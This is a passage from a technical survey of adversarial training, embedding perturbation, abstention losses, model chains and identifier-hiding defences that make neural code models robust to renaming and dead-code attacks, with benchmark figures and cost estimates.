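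When Jia and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and trained only the part that produces the output, the adversarial view raised F1 under attack on Python code summarization from 15.47 to 19.05, with clean F1 unchanged at about 25.5. Fine-tuning the whole network raised both scores but reduced the adversarial view's advantage under attack to 1 point. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning overwrites what the network learned in pre-training, so they changed the fine-tuning schedule. Standard adversarial training attacks the model at every batch, while their staggered version makes a full pass through the unmodified programs and then a pass in which it attacks each batch and trains on the result.

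ClawSAT combines the adversarial view with staggered fine-tuning. Each cell below gives a recurrent network's clean F1, followed by its F1 under an attack on one site. The scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Python summarization | Java summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 33.33 / 26.16 | 38.42 / 29.89 |
| None | Standard adversarial | 33.03 / 32.20 | 37.81 / 34.86 |
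| ContraCode | Normal | 36.28 / 28.97 | 41.37 / 33.01 |
| ContraCode | Staggered | 41.01 / 39.80 | 41.27 / 38.14 |
| Adversarial view | Standard adversarial | 32.97 / 32.65 | 38.86 / 36.10 |
| Adversarial view | Staggered (ClawSAT) | 42.12 / 40.70 | 41.77 / 38.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from the schedule. Staggered fine-tuning raises ContraCode's F1 under attack by 10.8 points on Python and 5.1 on Java, and the adversarial view adds 0.9 and 0.7, respectively. ClawSAT had the highest clean and attacked scores with a transformer on Python summarization (36.39 and 35.53) and with the recurrent network on Python code completion (58.80 and 57.21). In Java clone detection, where the model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, ClawSAT scored 69.73 clean and 69.25 under attack, but ContraCode alone lost only 0.4 points to the attack.

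The reason the schedule helps so much is unclear. According to the published algorithm, ClawSAT's fine-tuning updates the weights twice per batch, once on the unmodified programs and once on the attacked ones, so over ten epochs the model gets twice as many updates as under normal training. A normal run of twenty epochs would show how much of the 4.7-point gain in clean F1 on Python (Java had no such gain) comes from the extra updates, although Jia and colleagues say that ten epochs were enough for convergence.

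The choice of rewrites also mattered. With all rewrites allowed in pre-training, F1 under attack on Python was 40.54 after fine-tuning only on renamings and other replacements, 34.91 after fine-tuning only on inserted statements, and 40.70 after fine-tuning on both. When the test attack could use five sites instead of one, ClawSAT's score fell by only 2.6 points, to 38.10. However, training and testing use the same search for words, as in the experiments of Ramakrishnan and colleagues.

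### Perturbing embeddings instead of names

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid the search for words altogether. Their method, SPACE, adds a small change $\delta$ to the embeddings $e(x)$ of the program's tokens:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(w,e(x)+\delta,y)\Big]$$

An attack can use gradient steps to change embeddings directly. SPACE changes only the embeddings of identifiers, not those of keywords such as `if` and `return`. It adds the same $\delta$ at every occurrence of an identifier, because a consistent renaming would also change every occurrence in the same way. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT split names into fragments, but SPACE treats each identifier as a unit, so `string` may receive a different change in `string_a` than in `string_b`.

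The perturbed input does not correspond to a real program, because the shifted embedding almost never equals the embedding of an actual word. The limit $\epsilon$ provides a simple attack budget like the one used in image research, but it does not correspond to any set of renamings, because some new names lie far outside the limit and most points inside it are not names. Low loss throughout the region within the limit therefore guarantees nothing about real rewrites, and only tests can show whether the robustness carries over.

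In code search, the model finds the function that matches an English query. For this task, Li and colleagues built a fixed test set using three kinds of rewrite that had reduced performance the most in experiments by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Each cell gives the score on the original functions and then on the rewritten ones, averaged over six programming languages. The score is mean reciprocal rank as a percentage, so a query scores 100 if the right function comes first in the results, 50 if it comes second, and so on.

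| Model | Normal training | Perturbing all tokens | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 69.3 / 63.8 | 69.5 / 64.7 | 70.2 / 68.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.3 / 64.7 | 71.5 / 67.1 | 72.4 / 70.3 |

SPACE cuts the performance drop from code rewriting by about two-thirds, from 6.6 points to 2.1 for GraphCodeBERT. Much of this gain comes from perturbing only identifiers, since perturbing every token helps far less. The test is mild, though, because the rewrites were not chosen to fool the particular model. In defect detection, where attacks searched for harmful names, ALERT's success rate against GraphCodeBERT fell only from 76.95% to 65.89%.

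Training with worst-case changes to the identifiers' embeddings raised GraphCodeBERT's clean accuracy in defect detection from 64.06% to 66.12%. Random changes raised it to 65.08%, about half as much. Each score comes from a single run on 2,700 test functions and has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, so the difference between random and worst-case changes could be chance.

*Mutual Learning-Based Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Code Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also perturbs embeddings. Its method, MARVEL, trains two copies of a model, one on clean code and one on code with noisy identifier embeddings. Each copy is trained on the other's predictions as well as the correct answers, and a small network combines their outputs. Identifiers that receive more attention from the model start with more noise.

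Wang and colleagues tested three pre-trained models on five datasets against the attacks MHM, ALERT and CODA, a total of 45 combinations. They report that their method defended better than SPACE and another recent method, CREAM, in 43 of them, with accuracy within 2.43% of the original models'. Part of the advantage may come from using two networks, since combining models often helps even without adversarial training.

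### Searching without gradients

An inner attack can also search through real names and judge each one by the model's output, as MHM and the discrete attack of Gao and colleagues do. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) makes this search less random. A separate pre-trained network turns candidate variable names into vectors. The attack uses the results of earlier attempts to choose where in that vector space to look, then tries real names from there. It needs only the attacked model's predictions, not its weights. Zhang and colleagues also propose using the method for adversarial training, and *STRATA* (2020) proposes the same for another gradient-free attack.

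An attack that doesn't need the model's weights is useful to an outsider, but this matters less in training, because whoever trains a model normally has them. The examples it produces are real programs, and the search works even when parts of the model block gradients. However, it needs many predictions per program, so developers often run such attacks only once, against a finished model, and reuse the examples.

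*A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models of source code*, by Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), sorts the ways of using adversarial examples into five families:

- direct mixing, which adds them to the training set;
- composite loss, which has separate terms for clean and adversarial programs;
- adversarial fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model;
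- min-max training, which searches for new worst cases as the weights change;
- min-max training with a composite loss.

The study tested these on code summarization with code2seq and on identifying a program's author with another network. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, reports that starting from an already trained model shortened training and gave more robustness than the composite-loss methods and about as much as direct mixing. Repeating the search throughout training therefore does not seem necessary for a competitive result, though the study tested only one network per task.

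CodeGPTSensor+, from *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025), decides whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code. Its developers attacked a random 10% of the training programs, then fine-tuned the trained detector on a mixture of 70% original and 30% adversarial samples, which is data augmentation under the strict definition. They limited the adversarial share to save computation and to protect accuracy on unmodified code.

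### The cost of an inner attack

Training a neural network uses a forward pass, which computes the prediction and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Normal training needs one pair of passes per example and epoch. Adding an inner attack with $s$ gradient steps raises this to $s+1$ pairs, $s$ for the attack and one for the training update.

With 150,000 training programs and a computer that handles 250 pairs per second, a normal epoch takes 150,000 / 250 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. An epoch with a 1-step attack needs 300,000 pairs and takes 20 minutes, while an epoch with a 10-step attack needs 1,650,000 pairs and takes 110 minutes. Ten epochs take 1 hour 40 minutes without an attack, 3 hours 20 minutes with the 1-step attack, and 18 hours 20 minutes with the 10-step attack. The table applies the same rate to the methods above.

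| Method | Pairs of passes per program | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1 | 10 min |
| 1-step attack | 2 | 20 min |
| SPACE, 3 steps | 3 | 30 min |
| ClawSAT, fine-tuning only | 3 | 30 min |
| 10-step attack | 11 | 110 min |
| Srikant and colleagues, smoothed, 3 rounds | 34 | 5 h 40 min |
| Gradient-free search, 300 predictions | 101 | 16 h 50 min |

SPACE needs three pairs of forward and backward passes rather than four because each backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation. It averages the weight gradients from all three steps. The first step uses the unmodified program, so the model also trains on clean code. ClawSAT uses one pair for clean training, one for the attack and one for training on the attacked program. Its adversarial pre-training on about half a million methods requires extra compute, but one pre-trained network can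 serve several tasks.

The figure for Srikant and colleagues assumes three rounds, each with one gradient step for the site and ten for the smoothed word. They recommend one to three rounds for training, and a single round would take 2 hours per epoch. The last row assumes that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, so 300 predictions take as long as 100 pairs of forward and backward passes. Running that search once on 10% of the programs takes 1 hour 40 minutes in total, which explains the appeal of the approach in CodeGPTSensor+. These figures exclude the time needed to rewrite programs and convert them into the network's input format.

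Yefet and colleagues wrote that adversarial training takes about three times as long as normal training, which is consistent with one clean pass, one attack and one pass on the altered program. They also described a faster option, a single adversarial pass over the training data after normal training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues thought a fresh attack on every example would take too much computation, so they renewed the attack only every one or two epochs and chose the worst rewrite for a whole batch. In the example above, renewing a 10-step attack every second epoch reduces the average time per epoch from 110 minutes to 60, but between renewals the model trains on words chosen to attack its older weights.

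### Whether a stronger attack gives a more robust model

A stronger inner attack can produce a more robust model, but not reliably. The best evidence that it can help comes from Srikant and colleagues' experiment, where training on the strongest attack also gave the best protection against the two weaker ones. The model had therefore learned more than how to resist one search procedure. But all three attacks used the same six rewrites and chose their words by gradient, so the experiment did not test other kinds of attack.

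SPACE lowered the success rates of attacks that rename variables, although its training included no renamed programs, which is some evidence of wider protection. Searching for the worst case explains only part of the improvement, because random changes to the same identifiers also helped.

Other results suggest that attack strength often does not limit robustness. ClawSAT picks its sites at random, so its attack is weaker than the one Srikant and colleagues published a year earlier. Yet changing only the schedule, from standard to staggered adversarial training, raised ContraCode's F1 under attack on Python from 31.29 to 39.80. (Jia and colleagues give the starting value as 32.39 in another table.) *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) compares retraining on examples from three attacks: ALERT, CARROT and a new one that inserts code patterns. The gains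 were similar on two tasks. For a developer with a fixed computing budget, a one-step attack that covers renaming, combined with regular training on clean code, is therefore a sensible baseline to beat before trying a longer search.

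## Training a type-inference model that may abstain

All the models described so far must give an answer, even when the code does not contain enough information to determine it. In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev let a model that predicts types in JavaScript and TypeScript abstain. They combine abstention with adversarial training, a chain of specialised models, and a method for removing irrelevant parts of the input.

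The model chooses among nine labels: string, number, boolean, void, functions returning each of these four types, and `unk`, which stands for every other type. Each variable, constant and expression is a separate sample, so `x + y` gives three. The correct labels come from the TypeScript compiler. The dataset has 3,000 programs from popular GitHub projects, divided equally into training, validation and test sets. There are about 140,000 samples for training and 121,000 for testing. No project appears in more than one set.

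Bielik and Vechev illustrate the problem with this function:

```javascript
(hex, radix) => {
    v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
    red = v >> 16;
}
```

`parseInt` always returns a number, so the type of `v` is easy to infer, but the types of the two parameters are harder. In the illustration, a model that answers only when it is at least 90% certain predicts five types in this function and abstains on the parameters. After `hex` is renamed to `color`, a model without robust training wrongly labels `color` a number and the result of `substring` a boolean, each with 90% confidence. Its confidence that `v` is a number falls from 100% to 40%.

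### A loss that allows abstention

To let the network abstain, Bielik and Vechev add a tenth label, "abstain", and change the loss to

$$L=-\log\big(o\cdot p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{abstain}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ are the probabilities the network gives to the correct label and to abstaining, and $o$ is a constant that sets the reward for answering. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, derived this loss from betting on horse races and tested it on images. A gambler spreads some money over the horses and keeps the rest in reserve. The winning horse pays $o$ times the stake on it and the reserve keeps its value, so the expression inside the logarithm is the gambler's wealth after the race as a multiple of the starting wealth. If the network never abstains, the loss equals the usual loss minus the constant $\log o$, so training proceeds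 as normal.

The value of $o$ determines how certain the network must be for answering to be better than abstaining. Suppose the most likely label is right with probability $q$, given the network's input. Moving a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from a full reserve to that label changes the expected logarithm of wealth by about $\varepsilon(qo-1)$, which is a gain only if $q>1/o$. With $o=9$, this threshold is 11%, which the most likely of nine labels always reaches. With $o=2$ it is 50%, with $o=1.1$ it is 91%, and with $o=1$ answering is never better than abstaining. Liu and colleagues prove that, with $m$ labels, the best strategy never abstains if $o>m$ and always abstains if $o<1$.

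The table shows the loss for five possible outputs, using natural logarithms.

| Correct label | Abstain | Wrong labels | Loss at $o=9$ | Loss at $o=2$ | Loss at $o=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 10% | −1.87 | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | −0.92 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | −1.84 | −0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

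At $o=1$, the first three outputs have the same loss, although the correct label is the most likely in one of them and ruled out in another. The loss depends only on the total probability of the correct label and abstention, so it rises only when probability moves to wrong labels. In the fourth output, the correct label still has 70%, but the wrong labels have 30% instead of 10%, and the loss more than triples.

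As the last row shows, a network in this setting can reach zero loss by abstaining on everything, which makes it useless. To avoid this, Bielik and Vechev start training with $o$ equal to the number of labels, lower it gradually to 1, and continue at 1 until the loss settles. By the time $o$ reaches 1, the network already gives most of the probability to the correct label on easy samples, so their loss is close to zero and training barely pushes them towards abstention. When two hard samples look alike to the network but have different types, they pull probability towards different labels, but both pull it towards abstention.

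For an accuracy target below 100%, Bielik and Vechev stop lowering $o$ slightly above 1, just before the network starts to abstain on everything.

### Setting the threshold after training

The trained network outputs the most likely of the nine ordinary labels if $1-p_{\text{abstain}}$ is at least a threshold $h$, and abstains otherwise. A higher $h$ means fewer predictions and usually fewer mistakes. Training does not use $h$, so a developer can change this balance without retraining. Liu and colleagues set the threshold on validation data to obtain the desired coverage, the share of inputs for which the model predicts a label.

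This rule does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the labels. Suppose the network gives 30% to number, 25% to string, 5% to boolean and 40% to abstention. With $h=0.5$, the model answers "number" because the three labels total 60%, even though number has only half of that. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives another rule for the same loss, which accepts an answer only if $o$ times the largest label probability exceeds $p_{\text{abstain}}$. With $o=1$, that rule would abstain here, since 30% is less than 40%.

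### What adversarial training achieves alone

Bielik and Vechev first tried adversarial training without abstention. Their rewrites rename variables and object fields, replace constants, add function parameters and arguments, wrap expressions in more complicated ones, and insert dead code. Some of these change what a program computes, but they don't change its types.

The inner attack is a random search. Each attempt draws a number $t$ from a normal distribution centred on 0.1, then changes each position in the program with probability $t$, so one attempt can combine many edits. Training uses 20 attempts per sample and generates new ones in each epoch. Testing uses 1,300, of which 1,000 only rename and 300 also change the program's structure. Bielik and Vechev discuss using gradients to guide the search but do not use them in the experiments.

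They tested five networks. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads the nodes of the syntax tree in order, and DeepTyper adds a layer that connects variables with the same name. GCN, GGNN and GNT are graph networks, which represent the program as nodes joined by edges. The figures are medians of three runs.

| Network | Normal training: accuracy / robustness | Adversarial training: accuracy / robustness | Change in accuracy | Change in robustness |
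|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% / 44.9% | 87.5% / 51.9% | −0.7 | +7.0 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% / 52.4% | 87.1% / 55.1% | −1.3 | +2.7 |
| GCN | 82.6% / 49.1% | 81.9% / 49.3% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| GNT | 89.3% / 47.4% | 88.3% / 50.0% | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| GGNN | 86.7% / 52.1% | 86.1% / 57.9% | −0.6 | +5.8 |

The gains range from 0.2 to 7.0 points. GCN's gain is far smaller than the standard deviation across its runs, which is 3.1 points after adversarial training. DeepTyper's gain is about as large as the variation between its runs.

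The weak inner attack is one possible reason. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a harmful rewrite, 20 attempts have a 2% chance of finding one, compared with 73% for 1,300 attempts. The training search may be even weaker, because the published recipe, taken literally, draws a negative $t$ about 40% of the time. A negative $t$ leaves the program unchanged, so only about 12 of the 20 attempts would alter it.

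The test can also miss rare harmful attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 is harmful, 1,300 attempts will include no harmful ones 88% of the time, so all the robustness figures in this study are likely to be too favorable.

### Pruning the program graph

Bielik and Vechev offer a different explanation for the small gains. Their networks take a whole program as input, which may be hundreds of lines long, so an edit anywhere can affect every prediction. But most predictions require only a small part of the program. In the example, the type of `parseInt(...)` can be predicted from the function's name and the fact that the call has two arguments. If `hex` is left out of the input for this prediction, renaming it cannot change the answer.

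A graph network makes such a restriction possible. Each node of the syntax tree has a kind, such as "identifier" or "binary expression", and a value, such as `hex` or `+`. Edges connect neighbouring nodes in the tree, successive uses of the same variable, and each `return` statement with its function. The network passes information along edges, so a node cannot influence a prediction if no path leads from it to where the prediction is made.

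Bielik and Vechev look for the smallest set of edges that keeps the loss about the same. They group edges by type and by the kinds of node at each end, then keep or remove whole groups. The groups do not depend on names, so an attacker cannot bring back a removed edge by renaming a variable. Structural rewrites can still add nodes whose edges belong to a group that the method keeps.

The choice of groups takes four steps:

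1. For each prediction, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each node's embedding. The gradient's size, as a share of the total over all nodes, measures how relevant the node is.
2. Treat every node above a relevance cutoff as a source that sends out flow, in proportion to its relevance. The node whose type the network predicts receives all of it.
3. Find the cheapest way to carry the flow, paying for capacity in each group of edges.
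4. Remove every group that ends up with no capacity.

The third step is an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and whole-number variables:

$$\min\sum_{q}c_q\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le f_{st}\le c_{\phi(s,t)},\qquad r_v+\sum_s f_{sv}=\sum_t f_{vt}$$

Here $c_q$ is the capacity of group $q$, $f_{st}$ is the flow from node $s$ to node $t$, and $\phi(s,t)$ is the group of the edge from $s$ to $t$. For a source, $r_v$ is its relevance times 100, rounded down. For the destination, it is minus the sum of the sources' values, and for all other nodes it is zero. The last equation requires that all flow that enters or starts at a node also leaves it, except at the destination.

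In a small worked example, the network makes a prediction at node 1, with 30% of the relevance on node 1 and 70% on node 6. Node 1 needs no edge to reach itself, so only node 6 is a source, with 70 units of flow. The minimum-cost route runs from node 6 to node 3 and then to node 1. The method keeps the two groups that contain these edges, each with a capacity of 70. It also keeps an edge from node 5 to node 2, which belongs to the same group as the edge from node 3 to node 1. This extra edge does no harm here because nothing leads from node 2 to node 1 any longer.

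The constraint limits each edge separately, so once a group has a capacity of 70, all its edges can carry up to 70 units each without increasing the objective. Minimising the objective therefore tends to produce solutions that reuse a few groups across the whole dataset. Bielik and Vechev report that the solver took less than a second in all their experiments.

Abstention also allows more pruning. A network that had to answer every sample would need most of the edges to keep its accuracy, but one that may abstain on hard samples can drop the edges that only those samples need. Training alternates between pruning and adversarial training until the graph stops shrinking, and then sets the threshold. Pruning also leaves fewer names to check. Bielik and Vechev point out that for some predictions, so few remain that one could test every renaming.

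### A chain of specialised models

A single strict model answers only 17% to 20% of the samples. To raise this share, Bielik and Vechev remove the samples that the first model answered, write their types into the programs, and train a second model on the rest. They repeat this until a new model abstains on every remaining sample.

In the example function, the first model can label `parseInt(...)` as a number. The second model receives that label as input, so to label `v` it only has to learn that a variable has the same type as the value assigned to it. Each model has its own pruned graph, which is useful because the arguments affect the type of `radix` but not the type of `parseInt(...)`.

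The models in the chain must be trained in order because each needs the output of the one before it, so training ten models takes ten times as long as training one. A wrong type early in the chain becomes part of the input to every later model, and an attack that makes the first model abstain removes information that the second may need.

With an accuracy target of 100%, the GNT chain had seven models and the GGNN chain had eight. Each chain abstained on about 70% of the test samples. The GNT chain was right on 99.93% of its answers and had a robustness of 99.98%, while the GGNN chain was right on 99.80% and had a robustness of 99.01%. The remaining errors came from code structures that did not occur in training.

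Bielik and Vechev then added one more model, which had to predict a type for every sample on which the strict chain had abstained. This raised GGNN's robustness to 67.0%, from 52.1% after normal training and 57.9% after adversarial training alone. Its accuracy was 87.7%, a point higher than after normal training. GNT's robustness rose to 62.3%, also 14.9 points above normal training, but its accuracy fell by 2.7 points to 86.6%.

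These gains are large, but it is unclear how much each part of the method contributes. The comparison covers normal training, adversarial training and the complete method, but not a chain of unpruned models or pruning without adversarial training.

### What the robustness figure counts

Bielik and Vechev call a sample robust if the model is either correct or abstains under every rewrite that the attack tried. A model that always abstains therefore scores 100%. For models that answer everything, the measure is the same as robust accuracy, so the rise from 52.1% to 67.0% is an improvement in robust accuracy. The 99.98% is not comparable with these figures because most of it comes from abstentions.

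In the strict results, GNT correctly answered 29.3% of the unmodified samples, and 90.0% of those answers stayed correct under every rewrite tried, which is 26.4% of all samples. The corresponding figures for GGNN are 30.6%, 75.5% and 23.1%. The table compares the overall shares, 26.4% and 23.1%, with those of the models that always answer.

| Model | Correct under every rewrite tried | Never wrong, but abstains at least once | Wrong at least once |
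|---|---|---|---|
| GNT, normal training | 47.4% | 0% | 52.6% |
| GNT, full method, must answer | 62.3% | 0% | 37.7% |
| GNT, full method, strict | 26.4% | 73.6% | 0.02% |
| GGNN, normal training | 52.1% | 0% | 47.9% |
| GGNN, full method, must answer | 67.0% | 0% | 33.0% |
| GGNN, full method, strict | 23.1% | 75.9% | 0.99% |

The strict GNT chain gives barely half as many reliably correct answers as the normally trained network, but it almost never gives a wrong one. Whether it is the better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-c$. If an attacker picks the worst rewrite of every program, the strict chain needs $c$ above about 0.95 to outscore the GNT version that must always answer. On unmodified code, where the version that must always answer is right 86.6% of the time, the strict chain needs $c$ above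 about 4.3. An editor that suggests types may therefore do better with the version that always answers, while a tool that rewrites code automatically may need the strict chain.

GGNN is most vulnerable on samples where it initially abstains. Rewrites turned 1.46% of these abstentions into wrong answers, compared with 0.06% of its correct answers. For GNT, the rates were 0.01% and 0.00%. Rewrites also made GNT abstain on 10% of the samples it had answered correctly, and GGNN on about 24%. The measure counts these abstentions as successes for the model, even if the attacker wanted it to abstain.

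The results also do not show how many of the robust answers are `unk`, a label that counts as correct whenever the true type is outside the eight named ones. They include no test of a normally trained network with a threshold that limits it to the 30% of samples it is most certain about. Such a network might already be fairly robust on those easy samples, in which case the rest of the method would help less than the table suggests.

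### Later work on abstention in code models

Later research has mostly studied whether a model's confidence can reveal its ordinary mistakes. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021) tested whether existing uncertainty scores can filter out programs that differ from the training data. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, compared 13 such scores on seven code models, from CodeBERT to models with seven billion weights. The tasks were vulnerability detection and defect prediction, in which the model predicts whether a program works, gives wrong output, runs too long or crashes.

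They judged each score by rejecting the least certain predictions first and averaging the accuracy of the remaining ones over all rejection rates. On vulnerability detection, CodeBERT was 63.3% accurate without rejection, and its average was about 75.4% with several of the scores. Rejecting predictions at random would give an average of about 63%, and rejecting every wrong prediction before any correct one would give about 92%, so these scores achieve about 40% of the possible improvement.

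Calibration did not improve rejection much. It adjusts confidence so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions with 80% confidence are correct. For one of CodeBERT's scores, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 12.9% to 2.2%, but rejection results stayed nearly the same. This is because most calibration methods rescale the scores without changing their order, so at a given coverage the model still declines the same predictions. An abstention loss can change the order because it trains the network itself, but *Beyond Confidence* did not test one.

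*On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence* (2026) reports weaker results. For the scores it reports on two models, a randomly chosen correct prediction looked more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one between 50% and 66% of the time, where 50% is no better than guessing.

*When to Answer and When to Defer* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) proposes returning to training the model to abstain, either through a separate output or through an added "reject" class much like the abstain label of 2020. Cases the model declines would go to program-analysis tools. The preliminary results use a simpler method, in which a small predictor uses the network's raw outputs to estimate whether its answer is correct. On defect prediction, two seven-billion-weight models were more than 90% accurate on the 80% of cases they answered. In *Beyond Confidence*, models of the same families were right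 on 78% to 80% of all cases.

Models that write code can also abstain, but prompting them to do so is unreliable. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) instructed models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". One model, asked to check whether a number is a difference of two squares, still wrote a program that checks for a sum of two squares. Other methods compare several generated programs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that disagreement between different models exposes confident mistakes that comparing one model's programs with each other tends to miss. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses a distance-based uncertainty score to decide whether to reject the model's best solution.

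Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, add a statistical guarantee. They generate many test inputs automatically, use them to check a model's programs on a calibration set, and set a confidence threshold from the results. In their main setting, they guarantee with 90% confidence that the error rate among answered problems is at most 30%. A program counts as correct if it is expected to pass at least 65% of the tests.

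On a set of Python exercises, GPT-4o's error rate on the problems it answered fell from 43.1% to 22.4%, while the share it answered fell from 100% to 33.7%. As a share of all problems, wrong answers fell from 43.1% to 7.5% and correct ones from 56.9% to 26.2%. Jeong and colleagues report coverage next to the error rate, so a model cannot score well by declining everything. Their guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it does not hold against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

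## Hiding identifier names and building models that ignore them

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to names, but the names stay in the input, and a better search may still find one that misleads the model. A more direct defence is to replace identifiers with neutral placeholders before the model reads the code. Another is to build the network so that its computation cannot depend on which names the code uses. Both can give exact guarantees against renaming, but both discard whatever the names reveal about the code.

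### Placeholders

The following Python function computes a wage:

```python
def f(hours, rate):
    total = hours * rate
    return total
```

Numbering by first occurrence replaces the first variable with `VAR1`, the next new one with `VAR2`, and so on. Each variable keeps its placeholder throughout the function:

```python
def f(VAR1, VAR2):
    VAR3 = VAR1 * VAR2
    return VAR3
```

If an attacker renames `hours` to `ttypes`, the preprocessor still produces exactly this text, so the network receives the same input and produces the same output, whatever its weights are. With a vocabulary of 10,000 names, this holds for all 10¹² renamings of the function.

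The guarantee fails when the attacker adds a variable. With the unused line `spare = 0` at the top of the body, the numbered function becomes

```python
def f(VAR1, VAR2):
    VAR3 = 0
    VAR4 = VAR1 * VAR2
    return VAR4
```

The placeholder for `total` has changed from `VAR3` to `VAR4`, which may change the network's output. By adding between one and ten unused declarations, the attacker can change it to any placeholder from `VAR4` to `VAR13`. These ten options are far fewer than the 10¹² renamings, but they may be enough for the attack to succeed. Deleting unused variables before numbering would stop this particular attack, but Yefet and colleagues point out that no tool can recognise all unreachable code.

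Chirkova and Troshin (2020), in *A Simple Approach for Handling Out-of-Vocabulary Identifiers in Deep Learning*, compared numbering with random placeholders, which are drawn from a fixed list for each piece of code. The wage calculation might become `VAR801 = VAR38 * VAR412`. Adding an unused declaration no longer changes the other variables' placeholders predictably, but the same program can get different answers on different draws. Renaming doesn't affect the odds of any draw, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing a name. However, the guarantee applies to the distribution of answers rather than to a single answer. On both of the paper's tasks, numbering did as well as random placeholders or slightly better.

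The simplest option is to replace every variable with the same symbol, usually written UNK for "unknown". This removes more than the names. Chirkova and Troshin give an example with a bug:

```python
with open(myfnm) as myfp:
    data = myfnm.read()
```

The second line should call `myfp.read()`. A model can detect that the variable after `as` differs from the one before `read` if each has its own placeholder, but replacing both with UNK hides the bug.

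Numbering can also leak the answer. In the variable-misuse task, a model must find a wrongly used variable and point to the right one. The bugs in the training data are artificial. If the preprocessor numbered the variables before a bug was inserted, `VAR3` might appear ahead of `VAR2`, which never happens in correct code. Chirkova and Troshin therefore inserted the bugs before numbering the variables.

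### Hidden names compared with other defences

Yefet and colleagues compared several ways of protecting code2vec. Two of them replace all variables with UNK, one only at test time and the other in training as well. A third, outlier detection, hides at most one variable per method. It looks for the variable whose embedding lies farthest from the average of the others:

$$z^*=\arg\max_{z}\;\Big\|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S,\;v\neq z}e(v)-e(z)\Big\|_2$$

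Here $S$ contains all the identifiers and literals in the method, $e(v)$ is the embedding of $v$, and $z$ ranges over the variables. If the distance for $z^*$ exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces that variable with UNK. Otherwise it leaves the code unchanged. The idea is that a name chosen by an attacker will usually fit badly with its surroundings. Yefet and colleagues used validation data to set the threshold to 2.7.

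In the table, robustness is the share of correct predictions that the attack could not change. The dead-code attack adds one unused variable and searches for a name for it that makes the model predict wrongly.

| Defence | F1 on unmodified code | Robustness to renaming | Robustness to dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 22.8% |
| Names hidden at test time only | 80.0 | 100% | 100% |
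| Names hidden in training and testing | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (one pass) | 85.1 | 13.6% | 31.1% |
| Vocabulary of 100,000 names | 99.0 | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Vocabulary of 10,000 names | 92.7 | 6.6% | 31.1% |

The undefended model has an F1 of 100 because Yefet and colleagues tested only on methods that it had named correctly. This puts retrained models at a disadvantage, because they get no credit for correctly naming methods that the original got wrong. A model trained without names loses 9.6 points on this test, which is probably more than it would lose on the full test set.

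About half of the loss from hiding identifier names at test time comes from the mismatch with training. Code2vec loses 20 points when it is trained with names and tested without them, but only 9.6 when it is also trained without them.

Yefet and colleagues call outlier detection and adversarial training "sweet spots" between accuracy and robustness. Whether this is true depends on how often attacks happen. Multiplying F1 by robustness gives a rough score under the renaming attack: about 73 for outlier detection, 65 for adversarial training and 90 for the model trained without names. Without attacks, outlier detection beats the model trained without names by 7.5 F1 points. By this estimate, it loses that lead once attackers rewrite about 30% of the inputs.

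The figure for outlier detection also depends on the attacker not knowing about the filter. An attacker who knew could search only among names within the threshold. The filter hides only one variable per method, which suits a test in which the attack renames only one. Protection also varied with the wrong name the attacker wanted code2vec to predict. It was 99.98% for `mergeFrom` but 60.27% for `load`.

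The smaller vocabularies, which hide rare names and keep frequent ones, barely improved robustness. An attacker evidently doesn't need rare names, because common ones are just as strongly associated with wrong answers. The 100% scores against dead code don't prove that an extra declaration is harmless in itself, because once names are hidden, the attacker in this test has nothing left to choose.

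### What the names are worth

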